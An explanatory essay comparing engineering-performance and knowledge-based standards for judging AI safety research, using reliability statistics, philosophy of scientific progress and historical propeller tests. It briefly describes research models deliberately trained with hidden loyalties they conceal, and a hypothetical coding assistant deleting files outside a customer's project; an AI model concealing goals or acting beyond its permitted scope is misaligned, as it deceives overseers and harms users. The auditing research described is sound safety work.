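# Judging progress in AI safety research by engineering performance or by knowledge gained

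## Two standards for judging a safety result

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether by mistake, through misuse or by pursuing something their developers did not intend. Its results include filters that block dangerous requests, training methods, tests, and explanations of why a model gave a false answer. People judge such results by two standards. Under the engineering standard, research is progress to the extent that it makes a system or procedure more reliable, cheaper or faster. Under the knowledge standard, it is progress to the extent that it produces justified true claims, explanations or successful new predictions, though philosophers disagree about which of these matters most.

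The two standards often lead to the same judgment, but they can lead to different ones for present AI systems because these systems learn their behaviour from data instead of having a designer write it out. Most contain a neural network, a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in each output and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce it. When the finished network processes an input, it also computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which researchers can record and alter. They can read every one of these numbers and still not know why the network gave the answer it did. So a developer can make a failure rarer by changing the training data without learning what caused it, and a researcher can find the cause without being able to remove it.

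### Who has to judge, and what

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, includes both standards under "significance" in its reviewing guidelines. Reviewers consider whether a submission handles a difficult task better than earlier work and whether it advances understanding. A paper reporting a negative result need not offer a solution to the problem it exposes, but the result must change how researchers see an important question. In separate guidelines for competitions, NeurIPS (2026) asks for scientific insight and lasting resources, "not just a leaderboard".

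A funder has to choose among unfinished lines of research, and researchers also find them hard to compare. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, complained that researchers on alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) have no agreed way to tell which lines of work are succeeding. For example, they have no agreed measure of whether interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, is doing well, or whether some kinds of it are doing better than others. He wrote that people argue about it instead.

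A laboratory about to release a system needs to know, by a deadline, how often that system will fail as configured. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) holds that only measured results for the exact configuration can support a reliability claim, and that this evidence may stop being valid when the model, a prompt or a tool changes. An explanation is most useful to the laboratory when the old measurements no longer apply and someone has to guess what the change will do.

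The verdict also depends on how much work is being judged. A single paper can fail the engineering standard while the research programme around it passes, if a later paper turns the finding into a tool. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* treats this as normal in research, since most work takes a long time to become useful and the only foolproof way to judge its value is to wait. According to the essay, only the end goal of AI safety, building superintelligent AI safely, is extremely hard to verify.

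No one can judge the whole field by adding up its papers or its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared results across dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate with general ability and the amount of computing used to train the models. These scores could therefore rise year after year without any contribution from safety research. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability, which it scored by consistency, robustness and predictability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, found significant shortcomings and recommended borrowing from established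 risk management.

### The engineering standard

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. In the NASA handout *RELIABILITY*, Adams calls a reliability statement complete only when it gives the probability, the intended function, the time and the conditions. By that standard, "The assistant is 99.9% reliable" is incomplete because it gives only the probability.

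The intended function of an AI system is hard to define. Pan and colleagues count both wrong answers and unauthorised actions as failures, and they count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person. Two teams that define the function differently could report different failure rates from the same logs.

Once a team has settled the definition of a failure, it counts failures. If a system fails k times in n trials, the estimate of its failure rate p is k/n. When k is zero, the estimate is also zero, but a run without failures doesn't show that the system never fails. The rule of three gives a more useful figure, a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n when there are no failures in n independent trials. A system with failure rate p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and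 taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A system with a higher failure rate would get through all n trials without a failure less than 5% of the time.

The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the general form of this expression for a simulated control task, where about 45 clean runs are enough to bound the failure rate at 5% with 90% confidence. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies similar arithmetic to safety tests of language models and finds that ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 clean prompts, almost exactly what the rule of three predicts. Lower failure rates take more trials to rule out, and very low rates take more than any laboratory can run.

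The requirement that trials be independent is easy to break. A thousand prompts made by rewording ten originals may carry little more information than the ten. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports results from 100 answers for each combination of model, prompt and randomness setting. About 5.5% of answers failed even at the lowest setting, and tests with a single answer per prompt understated the risk. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) adds that repeated answers are not always independent of one another.

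Having enough independent trials supports only part of the inference. Kaur lists two more conditions: the test inputs must represent those of real use, and a pass must reflect a lasting property of the system, not just success on these particular items. Medicine has long used the rule of three for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that anyone citing "zero events" should first find out how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm.

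Cost includes money, computing, staff time and wrongly refused requests. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, guessed that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, had cost about 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model underneath it. He also proposed expressing lost performance as extra computing. If the safer model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the old model, the loss is 100% extra computing. Even a single experiment can take a lot of staff time. Marks estimated that one deliberately flawed test model had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work, although he thought he could build the next in 1.5 to 3 months.

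Wrong refusals are easy to leave out of an evaluation because users bear the consequences. A filter that refuses 1 in 200 legitimate requests turns away 5,000 a day on a service that receives a million legitimate requests a day. The engineering standard doesn't specify how to weigh these refusals against reliability. If a new filter prevents more harmful answers but also refuses more legitimate requests, judging whether it is better than the old one requires deciding how many wrong refusals are acceptable to prevent one harmful answer.

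Speed can mean the delay that a safety measure adds each time somebody uses the system, such as half a second while another model checks the answer. It can also mean the time researchers need to find a working remedy for a known problem. In an example from Leike's essay, OpenAI needed about nine months to take GPT-3 through its alignment training and about three for a later model, because the team could reuse data and code. Faster research matters because developers replace models quickly, and a remedy for a retired model does little for people using its replacement.

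### The knowledge standard

Under the knowledge standard, a claim counts as progress if it is true, researchers have good grounds for it, and it lets people explain or predict something they could not before. It does not have to be useful. Nobody can compare a claim directly with the truth, so researchers rely on indirect checks.

A claim gains support when researchers use it to make a new prediction that comes true. They write the prediction down before they see the data, and it should be one that would probably fail if the claim were false. An intervention is a more demanding test, in which researchers change the supposed cause and see whether the effect changes as predicted. This is well suited to neural networks because researchers can alter one set of activations, hold everything else fixed and run the same input again. A claim gains further support if it also holds for systems that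 nobody had studied when it was made, such as another company's model. Otherwise it may describe a quirk of one network. Researchers also have to rule out alternative explanations. For example, a detector that appears to recognise deception inside a model may be recognising longer prompts, and comparing prompts of equal length would show which.

No single check is enough to show that an explanation is correct. A rival explanation may lead to the same prediction, and an intervention may stop a behaviour by damaging something unrelated to its cause.

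Some researchers doubt that anyone can turn checks like these into a score. Marks had proposed that people who investigate AI models for hidden flaws adopt a shared metric and try to raise it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in a comment that great science comes from new scientific models that can't be compared quantitatively with the old ones. Marks answered that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a great way to show that an insight is real. His example was the physicists of 1945, who built a bomb that released more energy per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. Ngo replied that the bigger the advance, the harder it is to name beforehand the problems it will solve. He argued that powerful, novel predictions of any kind validate science, and that people who know in advance exactly which metrics they want to predict are doing engineering. Marks then agreed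 that bad metrics are worse than none, so the two mostly disagree about whether Marks's metric is a good one.

The bomb is a strong example because nobody could have built one by blind trial and error. But with learned systems, a team can try fifty training recipes, keep the one that works, and understand no more than it did at the start. Success at a hard task is therefore evidence of insight only to the extent that trial and error would have failed.

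### Model organisms and Goodhart's law

Testing whether a method finds hidden flaws requires models whose flaws are already known. Researchers therefore build model organisms (a term from biology), which are models they deliberately train to have a particular flaw. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 language models with implanted behaviours, such as hidden loyalties, that the models do not disclose when asked. Because the builders know which behaviours they implanted, they can tell whether an investigator missed one. Marks himself warns that if all the evidence came from model organisms, the field might develop techniques that work only on them. Proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a goal nobody can yet test directly, carry a similar risk.

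The general problem is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give the familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms, including the following two. First, a measure may correlate imperfectly with the goal. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone gets tall players who are much less skilled than it hoped. Second, hard optimisation may push a system outside the range in which the correlation held. For example, a developer who trains a model until it refuses every harmful prompt in a test set may get a model that refuses any prompt containing the word "knife".

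### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a company tests its coding assistant on 1,000 tasks, drawn independently from the kinds of task its customers send. The assistant deletes a file outside the customer's project 5 times.

One team adds new examples to the training data and tests the retrained assistant on 1,000 fresh tasks. The assistant deletes nothing it should not, but nobody knows why the new examples helped.

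Another team studies the original assistant and suspects that the deletions happen when a task mentions two folders, because the activations that represent the current folder switch to the wrong one. The team predicts that such tasks will fail often, then writes 200 of them to test this. Sixty fail, compared with none of 200 tasks of the same length that mention only one folder. When the researchers copy the suspect activation pattern into one-folder tasks, the deletions appear there too, but they have no remedy to offer.

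| | Retraining study | Diagnosis study |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in ordinary tasks | from 5 in 1,000 to 0 in 1,000 | unchanged |
| Cost | three weeks of staff time; 4 more wrong refusals per 1,000 requests | a year of staff time |
| Speed | no added delay; remedy ready in three weeks | no remedy |
| New prediction | none | came true |
| Intervention | failures fell, with no predicted mechanism | had the predicted effect |
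| Transfer to other systems | untested | untested |
| Alternative explanations | not examined | prompt length ruled out |

The retraining study does well under the engineering standard, though less well than "zero failures" suggests. It is fair evidence that the failure rate dropped but weak evidence of how far. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/1,000, or 0.3%, on the new rate, which would allow up to 3,000 deletions a month at a million tasks a month. The old rate is also uncertain, because five failures in 1,000 tasks fit any true rate from about 0.16% to 1.2%, a range that overlaps the new one. If the retraining had done nothing, each of the five failures would have been equally likely to occur in either set of tasks, and the chance of all five falling in the earlier set would be about 1 in 32.

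The evidence would be weaker still if the team had tried many batches of examples and reported the best. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, a useless change has about a 0.7% chance of showing no failures in 1,000 tasks. If the team tests twenty useless changes, each on fresh tasks, the chance that at least one shows no failures is about one in eight.

Under the knowledge standard, the retraining study counts for very little. It shows only that failures were rarer after this batch of examples than before, which gives no reason to expect the same from the next model. The diagnosis study counts for a good deal under this standard, although whether its findings transfer is still open, and for nothing under the engineering standard. It would be sensible for the company to release the retrained assistant, and a reviewer could still reasonably prefer the diagnosis paper. A funder would have to guess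 which team's next project will be worth more.

The diagnosis does change what the company can learn from testing, however. The original assistant failed 30% of two-folder tasks. If the retrained one still had that flaw at full strength, it would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through 20 such tasks without a failure, so 20 well-chosen tasks test the remedy better than the 1,000 ordinary ones. Kaur illustrates the general point with a hypothetical method that draws harm from an unsafe system 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. One attempt by that method can carry as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts from an ordinary benchmark. This helps only with the flaw that the team has diagnosed. If the assistant also deletes files for some other reason, the 20 tasks may never reveal it, and the company has only the bound of 3 in 1,000.

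## What philosophers count as progress in science and in technology

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether engineering makes progress in the same sense as science. Henryk Skolimowski argued in *The Structure of Thinking in Technology* (1966) that it does not, because science investigates what exists and progresses by gaining knowledge, while technology tries to create what does not yet exist and progresses by producing more effective things. He also held that each branch of engineering has its own measure of effectiveness, such as accuracy in surveying, durability in civil engineering and efficiency in mechanical engineering.

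Jarvie (1966), in *The Social Character of Technological Problems*, agreed that technology has a different philosophy and method from science but disputed that it has a single aim. Society sets engineers their problems, which can be very different. An army that has to cross a river next week and a city that needs a crossing for a century both want a bridge, but durability matters little to the army. If Jarvie is right, judging whether an engineer has made progress requires knowing who set the problem and what they wanted.

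In *Remarks on technological progress*, Niiniluoto (1984) keeps the distinction between scientific and technological progress but leaves room for Jarvie's objection. He measures scientific progress by qualities such as truth, information and explanatory power, and technological progress by how well a tool performs its intended function. People can say unambiguously that tractors have improved if they agree on which qualities of a tractor matter and how much, but they have no common scale if they disagree about, for instance, how heavily to count environmental damage.

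### Measuring technical progress

Quintanilla (1998), in *Technical Systems and Technical Progress*, still thought that an objective measure was possible. He distinguished three views of technology. On the cognitive view, technology is practical knowledge based on science, and it progresses when that knowledge grows. On the instrumental view, it is a stock of artefacts, and its progress depends on how many human needs they can satisfy and how important those needs are. Quintanilla preferred the praxiological view (from the Greek for action), on which the basic unit is an artefact together with its user and the materials it works on. A washing machine, for example, does nothing until somebody puts in clothes and soap and picks a programme. On this view, technology progresses when people gain more power to make things turn out as they intend.

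The retraining study of the file-deleting coding assistant counts as progress on the praxiological view but as very little on the cognitive view, and the reverse is true of the diagnosis study. The philosophy of technology therefore contains the same disagreement between judging by engineering performance and judging by knowledge gained, and calling AI safety a branch of engineering doesn't settle it.

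Quintanilla's measure compares O, the set of outcomes that people intend a system to produce, with R, the set of outcomes it does produce. Effectiveness is the share of intended outcomes that come about, |O ∩ R| / |O|. Efficiency is |O ∩ R| / |O ∪ R|, which also falls when the system produces unintended outcomes. His example is killing flies with sledgehammers, which is effective but very inefficient.

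Suppose a filter is meant to stop the 10 harmful requests in a batch, so there are 10 intended outcomes. One filter stops all 10 but also stops 40 legitimate requests. Its effectiveness is 10/10, or 1, but its efficiency is 10/50, or 0.2. Another filter stops 8 harmful requests and 2 legitimate ones. Its effectiveness is 8/10, or 0.8, and its efficiency is 8/12, or about 0.67.

The filter that let two harmful requests through gets the higher efficiency score. Quintanilla calls the measure independent of anyone's values, since users who care about different things can still agree on what a machine was supposed to do and what it did. That description is independent of values, but the formula is not, because it gives every outcome equal weight and so treats one wrong refusal as exactly as bad as one missed harmful request. Quintanilla concedes that a theory of technological progress cannot avoid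 value questions, because somebody has to choose the objectives.

Weighting the outcomes differently does not remove the difficulty either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* describes a 2005 argument by Maarten Franssen that compares choosing between engineering designs to holding an election. Each criterion, such as cost or safety, produces a ranking of the designs, like a voter's ranking of candidates. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no general method of combining such rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, and later versions of the theorem cover numerical scores too. A filter that is better on every criterion is still better overall. But when the criteria conflict, "the optimal design" usually has no rigorous meaning, and someone has to choose the weights because the measurements do not determine them.

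Quintanilla's account of technological progress includes innovation as well as efficiency. Innovation means that technology extends control to things nobody could control before. A crude first method for detecting a kind of failure that had always gone unnoticed could therefore count as progress even if it scored poorly.

### Nearness to the truth and problems solved

Philosophers of science have mostly asked a narrower question: when does a change in what scientists accept count as an improvement? They call such an improvement cognitive progress. More funding or better instruments may help bring it about, but they don't count as cognitive progress themselves. Four answers to the question dominate the debate. This account draws on two surveys, both written by parties to that debate. Niiniluoto wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002, revised 2024), and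 Dellsén defends an answer of his own in *Scientific Progress*.

Science seems to progress even through false theories, which is a problem for the simplest account, that science progresses when it discovers truths. Dalton thought atoms were indivisible. Thomson found electrons and proposed that they were spread through a positively charged mass. Rutherford put most of the mass in a nucleus, and Bohr restricted the electrons to certain states. All of these theories are, strictly speaking, false, but hardly anyone would prefer an earlier one to its successor.

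Karl Popper proposed that science progresses by getting closer to the truth. He counted one theory as closer to the truth than another if it had more true consequences and fewer false ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller showed that this definition cannot rank two false theories, the case where ranking is most needed. Niiniluoto and others replaced it with a measure of how similar the world a theory describes is to the actual world.

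His measure combines two distances. One runs from the truth to the closest answer that the theory allows. The other adds up the distances to all the answers it allows, as a share of the total for every possible answer, so that a vague theory pays for the errors it leaves open. The score is

Tr = 1 − (a × closest distance + b × share of total distance).

One example is the question of how many planets orbit the Sun, with possible answers from 1 to 20 and a true answer of 8. The scores here divide each distance by 19, the largest gap between two answers, and use a = 2/3 and b = 1/3, a ratio that Niiniluoto finds reasonable in many applications. The answer "9" scores 0.96. "Somewhere from 1 to 20" is true but scores only 0.67, because it rules out none of the possible answers and so amounts to admitting ignorance. "20" scores lower still, at 0.54.

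In the encyclopedia entry's example, somebody who believes that the number of planets is 9 or 20 scores 0.92 on these settings. That person then learns, correctly, that the number is 8 or 20 and concludes that it is 20, which lowers the score to 0.54. A correct finding can lead researchers away from the truth if they add it to a mistaken theory, so the value of a finding depends partly on what else they believe.

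Since nobody knows the true answer, scientists can only estimate the score. They calculate what it would be if each possible answer were true, then average the results, weighting each by that answer's probability given the evidence. Niiniluoto therefore distinguishes real progress from apparent progress. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift was close to the truth when he proposed it, but its estimated score was low given the evidence then available. A funder choosing among unfinished lines of AI safety research can compare them only by their estimated scores.

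The most troublesome objection is Miller's argument that a theory's closeness to the truth depends on the language used to state it. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecast says cold, rainy and windy, which is one mistake, and a rival says cold, dry and still, which is three. Now call weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. The actual weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. In these terms the first forecast makes three mistakes and its rival makes one. The new words are odd, but the words in each vocabulary can be defined using the other, and it is hard to say why either vocabulary is the right one for counting errors. Explanations of neural networks have the same problem, because the number of mistakes in an explanation can depend on which internal components the researchers choose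 to count.

Thomas Kuhn, whom critics of metrics in alignment research also cite, wanted to explain scientific progress without appealing to truth. He held that scientific revolutions change the concepts in which scientists state their theories, so nobody can compare the truth of theories from before and after a revolution. In his view, science progresses because later theories solve more puzzles. Larry Laudan developed this idea by crediting a theory for the number and importance of the empirical problems it solves, and marking it down for problems that only its rivals solve and for conceptual problems such as internal contradictions. By this standard, Bohr's model of the atom was better than Rutherford's because it explained the fixed wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits.

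Laudan's best argument is that people can apply his standard. They can tell whether a theory solves the problems their field recognises, but they can't look past their evidence to check whether the theory is true. Scientists have discarded many theories they once took to be true. Laudan sees no reason to adopt a goal if nobody can tell whether they are approaching it. Niiniluoto answers that a goal can be rational without a routine test for reaching it, as long as there are reasonable indicators of progress towards it.

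Alexander Bird illustrated a drawback of leaving truth out of the definition of progress. Nicole Oresme, a fourteenth-century scholar, believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. A theory that explained how the blood did this would solve a problem that Oresme's contemporaries recognised, so it would count as progress on Laudan's account, even though the blood does not split diamonds.

Counting solved problems is also hard because the same result can be divided into problems in different ways. Newton's mechanics gives the orbit of Mars, which might count as one solved problem, or as infinitely many if the position of Mars at each moment is a separate problem. A benchmark avoids this difficulty only because its makers decide in advance what counts as one task.

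Yafeng Shan revises Laudan's account. He holds that science progresses when researchers propose more useful problems together with their solutions, and he counts a proposal as useful only if other investigators can repeat and build on it. He also drops Laudan's requirement that scientists can always tell whether they are making progress. Bird and Dellsén reply that the discovery of X-rays was progress although it introduced no new exemplary practice of the kind Shan describes.

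### Knowledge, luck and understanding

Bird's own account, published in 2007, is that science progresses when knowledge accumulates. To know something, a person must have a true belief and adequate grounds for it, and many philosophers think even this isn't always enough.

Bird's main argument uses the case of René Blondlot, a French physicist who believed he had discovered a new form of radiation, N-rays. Blondlot relied on faint visual impressions that he had reason to think unreliable. N-rays do not exist, but Bird asks readers to suppose that they do. Blondlot's belief would then have added a truth to physics, so an account based on truth or truthlikeness seems to imply that physics had made progress. Bird thinks it plainly would not have, because Blondlot would merely have been lucky. On Bird's account, progress requires knowledge, and a lucky guess is not knowledge.

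Dellsén cites some survey evidence that many, though not all, people share this intuition. He also doubts how much it should count, since the question is which changes improve science, not how people use the word "progress". Other philosophers accept the intuition and explain it differently. Darrell Rowbottom considers evidence valuable as a means to true theories. Gustavo Cevolani and Luca Tambolo say that Blondlot might have made real progress, but that nobody would have been justified in claiming so, which fits Niiniluoto's distinction between real and estimated progress.

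These replies weaken the example, but an institution that has to act on results has a reason to side with Bird. Suppose a laboratory releases a safety filter after testing it on prompts that had leaked into the filter's training data, and the filter happens to work well. The laboratory's belief that the filter works is true by luck. Users are safer, but the laboratory has no more reason to trust its next filter than it would have had without the test.

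The history of the atom is harder for Bird to explain, because knowledge has to be true and yet one false theory of the atom seems to have improved on another. He replies that a false theory can entail a weaker, true claim that scientists can know, such as that the atom is approximately as Rutherford described it. Juha Saatsi objects that this knowledge would often come too late. Physicists can see how far Newton's mechanics is approximately true only by comparing it with Einstein's theory, which Newton didn't have. The encyclopedia entry adds that when astronomers adopted Copernicus's theory, they rejected the claim that the Earth stands at the centre instead of keeping Ptolemy's theory as approximately true.

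Dellsén's noetic account identifies progress with understanding. In its 2016 version, science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or reliably predict more than they could before. They don't need to have adequate evidence for the explanation or even believe it.

Dellsén supports this with two counterexamples to Bird. In 1905 Einstein explained Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, by the movement of molecules. The theory he relied on was still highly speculative, so on Dellsén's reading the explanation didn't yet amount to knowledge, but it was an obvious advance. In the second example, births outside Berlin's hospitals rise and fall with the number of storks around the city. Someone who has checked the figures knows the correlation exists, but it explains nothing, and Dellsén denies that learning it is scientific progress.

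Seungbae Park objects that people who understand a phenomenon do hold beliefs, at least that the phenomenon is real and that the confirmed predictions are true. He also counts Wegener's poorly supported theory as progressive because it prepared the way for plate tectonics. Dellsén answers that Park confuses what helps progress with what progress consists of. Bird points to astronomers' star catalogues and the discovery of X-rays, which seem to be progress even though they explain nothing.

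The stork example is weaker than the one about Brownian motion, because people may dismiss the fact about storks for being trivial rather than for being unexplained. Most people would consider it an advance to learn of an unexplained correlation between a drug and a birth defect.

In his later work, Dellsén ties understanding to dependency relations, such as what causes what. *The Noetic Approach* also moves progress from the minds of scientists to the public record. On its account, science progresses when it makes information available that lets relevant members of society understand a phenomenon better. By this definition, a laboratory that explained a failure but kept the explanation secret would contribute nothing. Niiniluoto objects that informing engineers, doctors and students is an important consequence of research, not part of scientific progress itself.

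### Technology as applied science

The contrast between science and technology would matter less if technology only applied scientific knowledge. Mario Bunge defended a careful version of that idea in 1966. He agreed with Skolimowski that technology is about action, but argued that theory supports the action throughout, which sets technology apart from crafts. Some technological theories, such as the theory of flight, concern the thing acted on and are largely applications of existing science. Others concern the action itself, such as theories of how best to distribute aircraft over a region. These arise within applied research, although their developers use scientific methods.

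According to the encyclopedia's entry on technology, Bunge and Skolimowski do not really conflict, since two activities can have different aims and still use much the same means. However, Bunge's view makes it hard to see what engineers know that they didn't first learn from scientists. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of his field, answered that question with case studies in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990).

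Vincenti sorted design knowledge into six kinds: the basic principle by which a device works and the usual arrangement of its parts; specifications; theoretical tools; quantitative data; practical considerations learned on the job; and ways of going about a design, including habits of judgement. Scientists supply some of the theory and data. Engineers have to produce much of the rest, because a designer's questions concern particular shapes and materials under particular conditions, and no scientist has had a reason to answer them. An overview of the philosophical response, *Philosophical Explorations*, reports that philosophers found the list sensible but thought Vincenti had drawn it from his cases in a rather ad hoc way.

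### The propeller tests

In one of those cases, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested aircraft propellers at Stanford University from 1916 to 1926, using a small wind tunnel built under a $4,000 contract from the US government's aeronautics committee, the forerunner of NASA. Painter (2023), in *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*, puts the total at 125 propellers. They came in families that differed in blade twist and other features of blade shape.

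The first report, Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, covers 48 wooden model propellers, each about 3 feet across. The engineers spaced the models fairly regularly over the range of possible designs rather than looking for one excellent propeller. In each run, they held the wind roughly constant, at about 30 or 40 miles per hour, and varied how fast the propeller turned.

They took four measurements. The propeller's shaft could slide forwards, so a balance at the other end could measure its pull, or thrust. A spring in the drive shaft twisted under load, and the angle gave the torque, the turning force the motor had to supply. The operator found this angle by moving an electrical contact until a telephone receiver clicked. A paper drum and a pendulum recorded the revolutions, and a pressure gauge measured the air speed.

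From these four numbers an engineer can work out how much of the motor's power the propeller turns into useful work:

efficiency = (thrust × air speed) / (2π × revolutions per second × torque).

In an invented but plausible example, a model propeller pulls with a force of 5 pounds in a 30-mile-an-hour wind (44 feet per second), so it does 220 foot-pounds of useful work each second. If it turns 20 times a second against a torque of 2.5 pound-feet, the motor supplies about 314 foot-pounds each second. The efficiency is the ratio of useful work to work supplied, or about 0.70.

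To apply that figure to a real aircraft, engineers use a law of similitude, a rule for when a model and a full-sized object behave alike. For propellers, the rule uses the ratio of the air speed to the product of the revolutions per second and the diameter. For the 3-foot model, this ratio is 44 / (20 × 3), or about 0.73. A propeller of the same shape, 9 feet across and also turning 20 times a second, has the same ratio at 90 miles an hour, so its efficiency at that speed should also be close to 0.70. Plotting efficiency against this ratio gives one curve for each shape.

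A designer could use a set of such curves to look for the propeller shape that performed best with an engine that delivered its power at a certain speed and an airframe that needed a certain thrust. Painter describes this matching of propeller, engine and airframe as the main gain, and says aircraft engineers used the data for many years. The work became more important after the 1930s, when pilots could change the angle of the blades in flight.

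The designers gained all this even though existing theories of how a propeller blade acts on the air were not accurate enough for engineers to choose between designs. Vincenti saw the tests as an example of a general method, parameter variation, in which engineers systematically vary the features that define a device, or the conditions in which it runs, and record how it performs. The resulting data let them work without a usable quantitative theory.

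The result counts as knowledge, not just a set of useful figures. In Vincenti's scheme, quantitative data is a kind of design knowledge in its own right. The curves were true of the propellers, within the accuracy of the instruments, and the engineers had good grounds for them. Other people could also use them for aircraft that Durand and Lesley had never seen. Engineers had also learned the method itself and could teach it. The Society for the History of Technology's *Walter Vincenti* records that he drew the same conclusion about the design of the Britannia Bridge in Wales, whose builders acquired knowledge that he considered quite different from scientists' theoretical insight.

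The tests also differ from a blind search through training recipes, after which a team knows only which recipe performed best. Durand analysed and published the results for all 48 forms, so a reader could see how performance changed with shape and estimate how a shape between two tested ones would perform.

The engineers spent years looking for the limits of this knowledge. Lesley ran a follow-up programme in 1918 with further blade angles, a model whose angle he could adjust, and tests of 67 models in still air. Durand and Lesley's *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight* compared five full-sized propellers on an aeroplane with wind-tunnel models of similar shape. Weick and Wood (1928) considered tests on models "not entirely satisfactory" and described a new government tunnel with an air stream 20 feet wide that could take a real propeller. Because the engineers had no theory to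 explain why the curves looked as they did, they could find out where the models stopped being a good guide only by building something bigger.

Engineers had made these measurements to help designers, but other researchers used them as evidence in looking for the missing explanation of how propellers work. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* aimed to find the mechanism behind a propeller's action and to check the usual physical account of it. It compared the speed that the propeller gives to the air with the speed of the blade tips, each relative to the speed of flight, and found a straight-line relationship across the range that matters in flight. The slope of the line depended mainly on the width of the blade.

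Engineers can also test a theory for its usefulness. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti recalls his research from 1946 to 1948, when he measured a family of 19 related wings at supersonic speeds and compared the results with theoretical analysis. A designer wants to know how far off the theory's predictions are and for which wings, and can keep using a theory that is somewhat wrong.

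### Credit for a method that nobody can explain

If a safety method works and nobody knows why, Skolimowski and Quintanilla would both count it as technological progress, provided that its side effects do not outweigh the benefit. Some philosophers would also count it as scientific progress. Nicholas Rescher defines progress by growing success in solving problems and controlling things, and Heather Douglas by a greater capacity to predict and intervene. Nancy Cartwright and colleagues propose to replace truth with reliability as the ultimate goal of science. Niiniluoto objects that definitions like Rescher's and Douglas's turn scientific progress into technological progress. That description is fair, but someone who rejects the distinction between pure and applied science, as Douglas does, will not see a fault in such definitions.

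Although Laudan emphasizes solving problems, his account would not count a recipe without a theory as progress. For him, a theory solves a problem when the statement of the problem follows from the theory, and nothing follows from a recipe alone. Shan requires only that other people can repeat a practice and use it in their own investigations, so he could count a recipe that works for several teams.

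Bird's account is built on knowledge, but it can also give credit here, because knowing that something works requires evidence, not an explanation of why it works. The test on 1,000 fresh tasks supplied that evidence and so produced a small piece of knowledge. If the company had released its retrained assistant untested, and the assistant had in fact stopped deleting files, the customers would have been better off but nobody would have learned anything.

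Whether an engineering claim counts as knowledge can depend on its phrasing. Engineers often state what they know as advice of the form "to achieve X, do Y." Georg Henrik von Wright, who studied the logic of such statements, tended to deny that they are true or false. If he is right, they can't be knowledge in Bird's sense. Niiniluoto thinks they can be true or false. The company can avoid the dispute by claiming only that, after training on these examples, this assistant deletes files in fewer than 3 tasks out of 1,000. That claim is either true or false, and the evidence for it is fairly good.

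On Niiniluoto's own account, the amount of progress depends on the question. The retraining study brings the company closer to the truth about how often its assistant now fails, but not about what causes the failures. Dellsén's 2016 version judges progress by what people can predict or explain. The propeller curves do well by that test, since they let designers predict the performance of new combinations, while one retraining run on one assistant supports very few predictions. The curves also pass his later test, at least in part. Durand and Lesley varied the shapes and watched the thrust change, so they found what thrust depends on and not a coincidence like the storks.

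The diagnosis study fares better under these accounts. Bird, Niiniluoto and Dellsén would all count it as progress, and Douglas would have to count it as partial progress, because the team could predict which tasks would fail and could make the assistant delete files on demand. Douglas's definition doesn't require the new ability to be useful to customers.

The company could improve the standing of its retraining method without explaining why it works. Following Durand's approach, it could systematically vary the number and kind of new examples, repeat the tests on several models, and publish the failures with the successes. Other teams could then predict roughly what a given batch of examples would do. How well this would work is uncertain. Durand and Lesley could describe a propeller with a handful of measurements, and its performance changed smoothly as they altered them. Nobody has a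 comparably short list of the training-set features that matter, and the company has no law of similitude for predicting one model's failure rate from another's.

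## The Comet airliner and the limits of reliability testing

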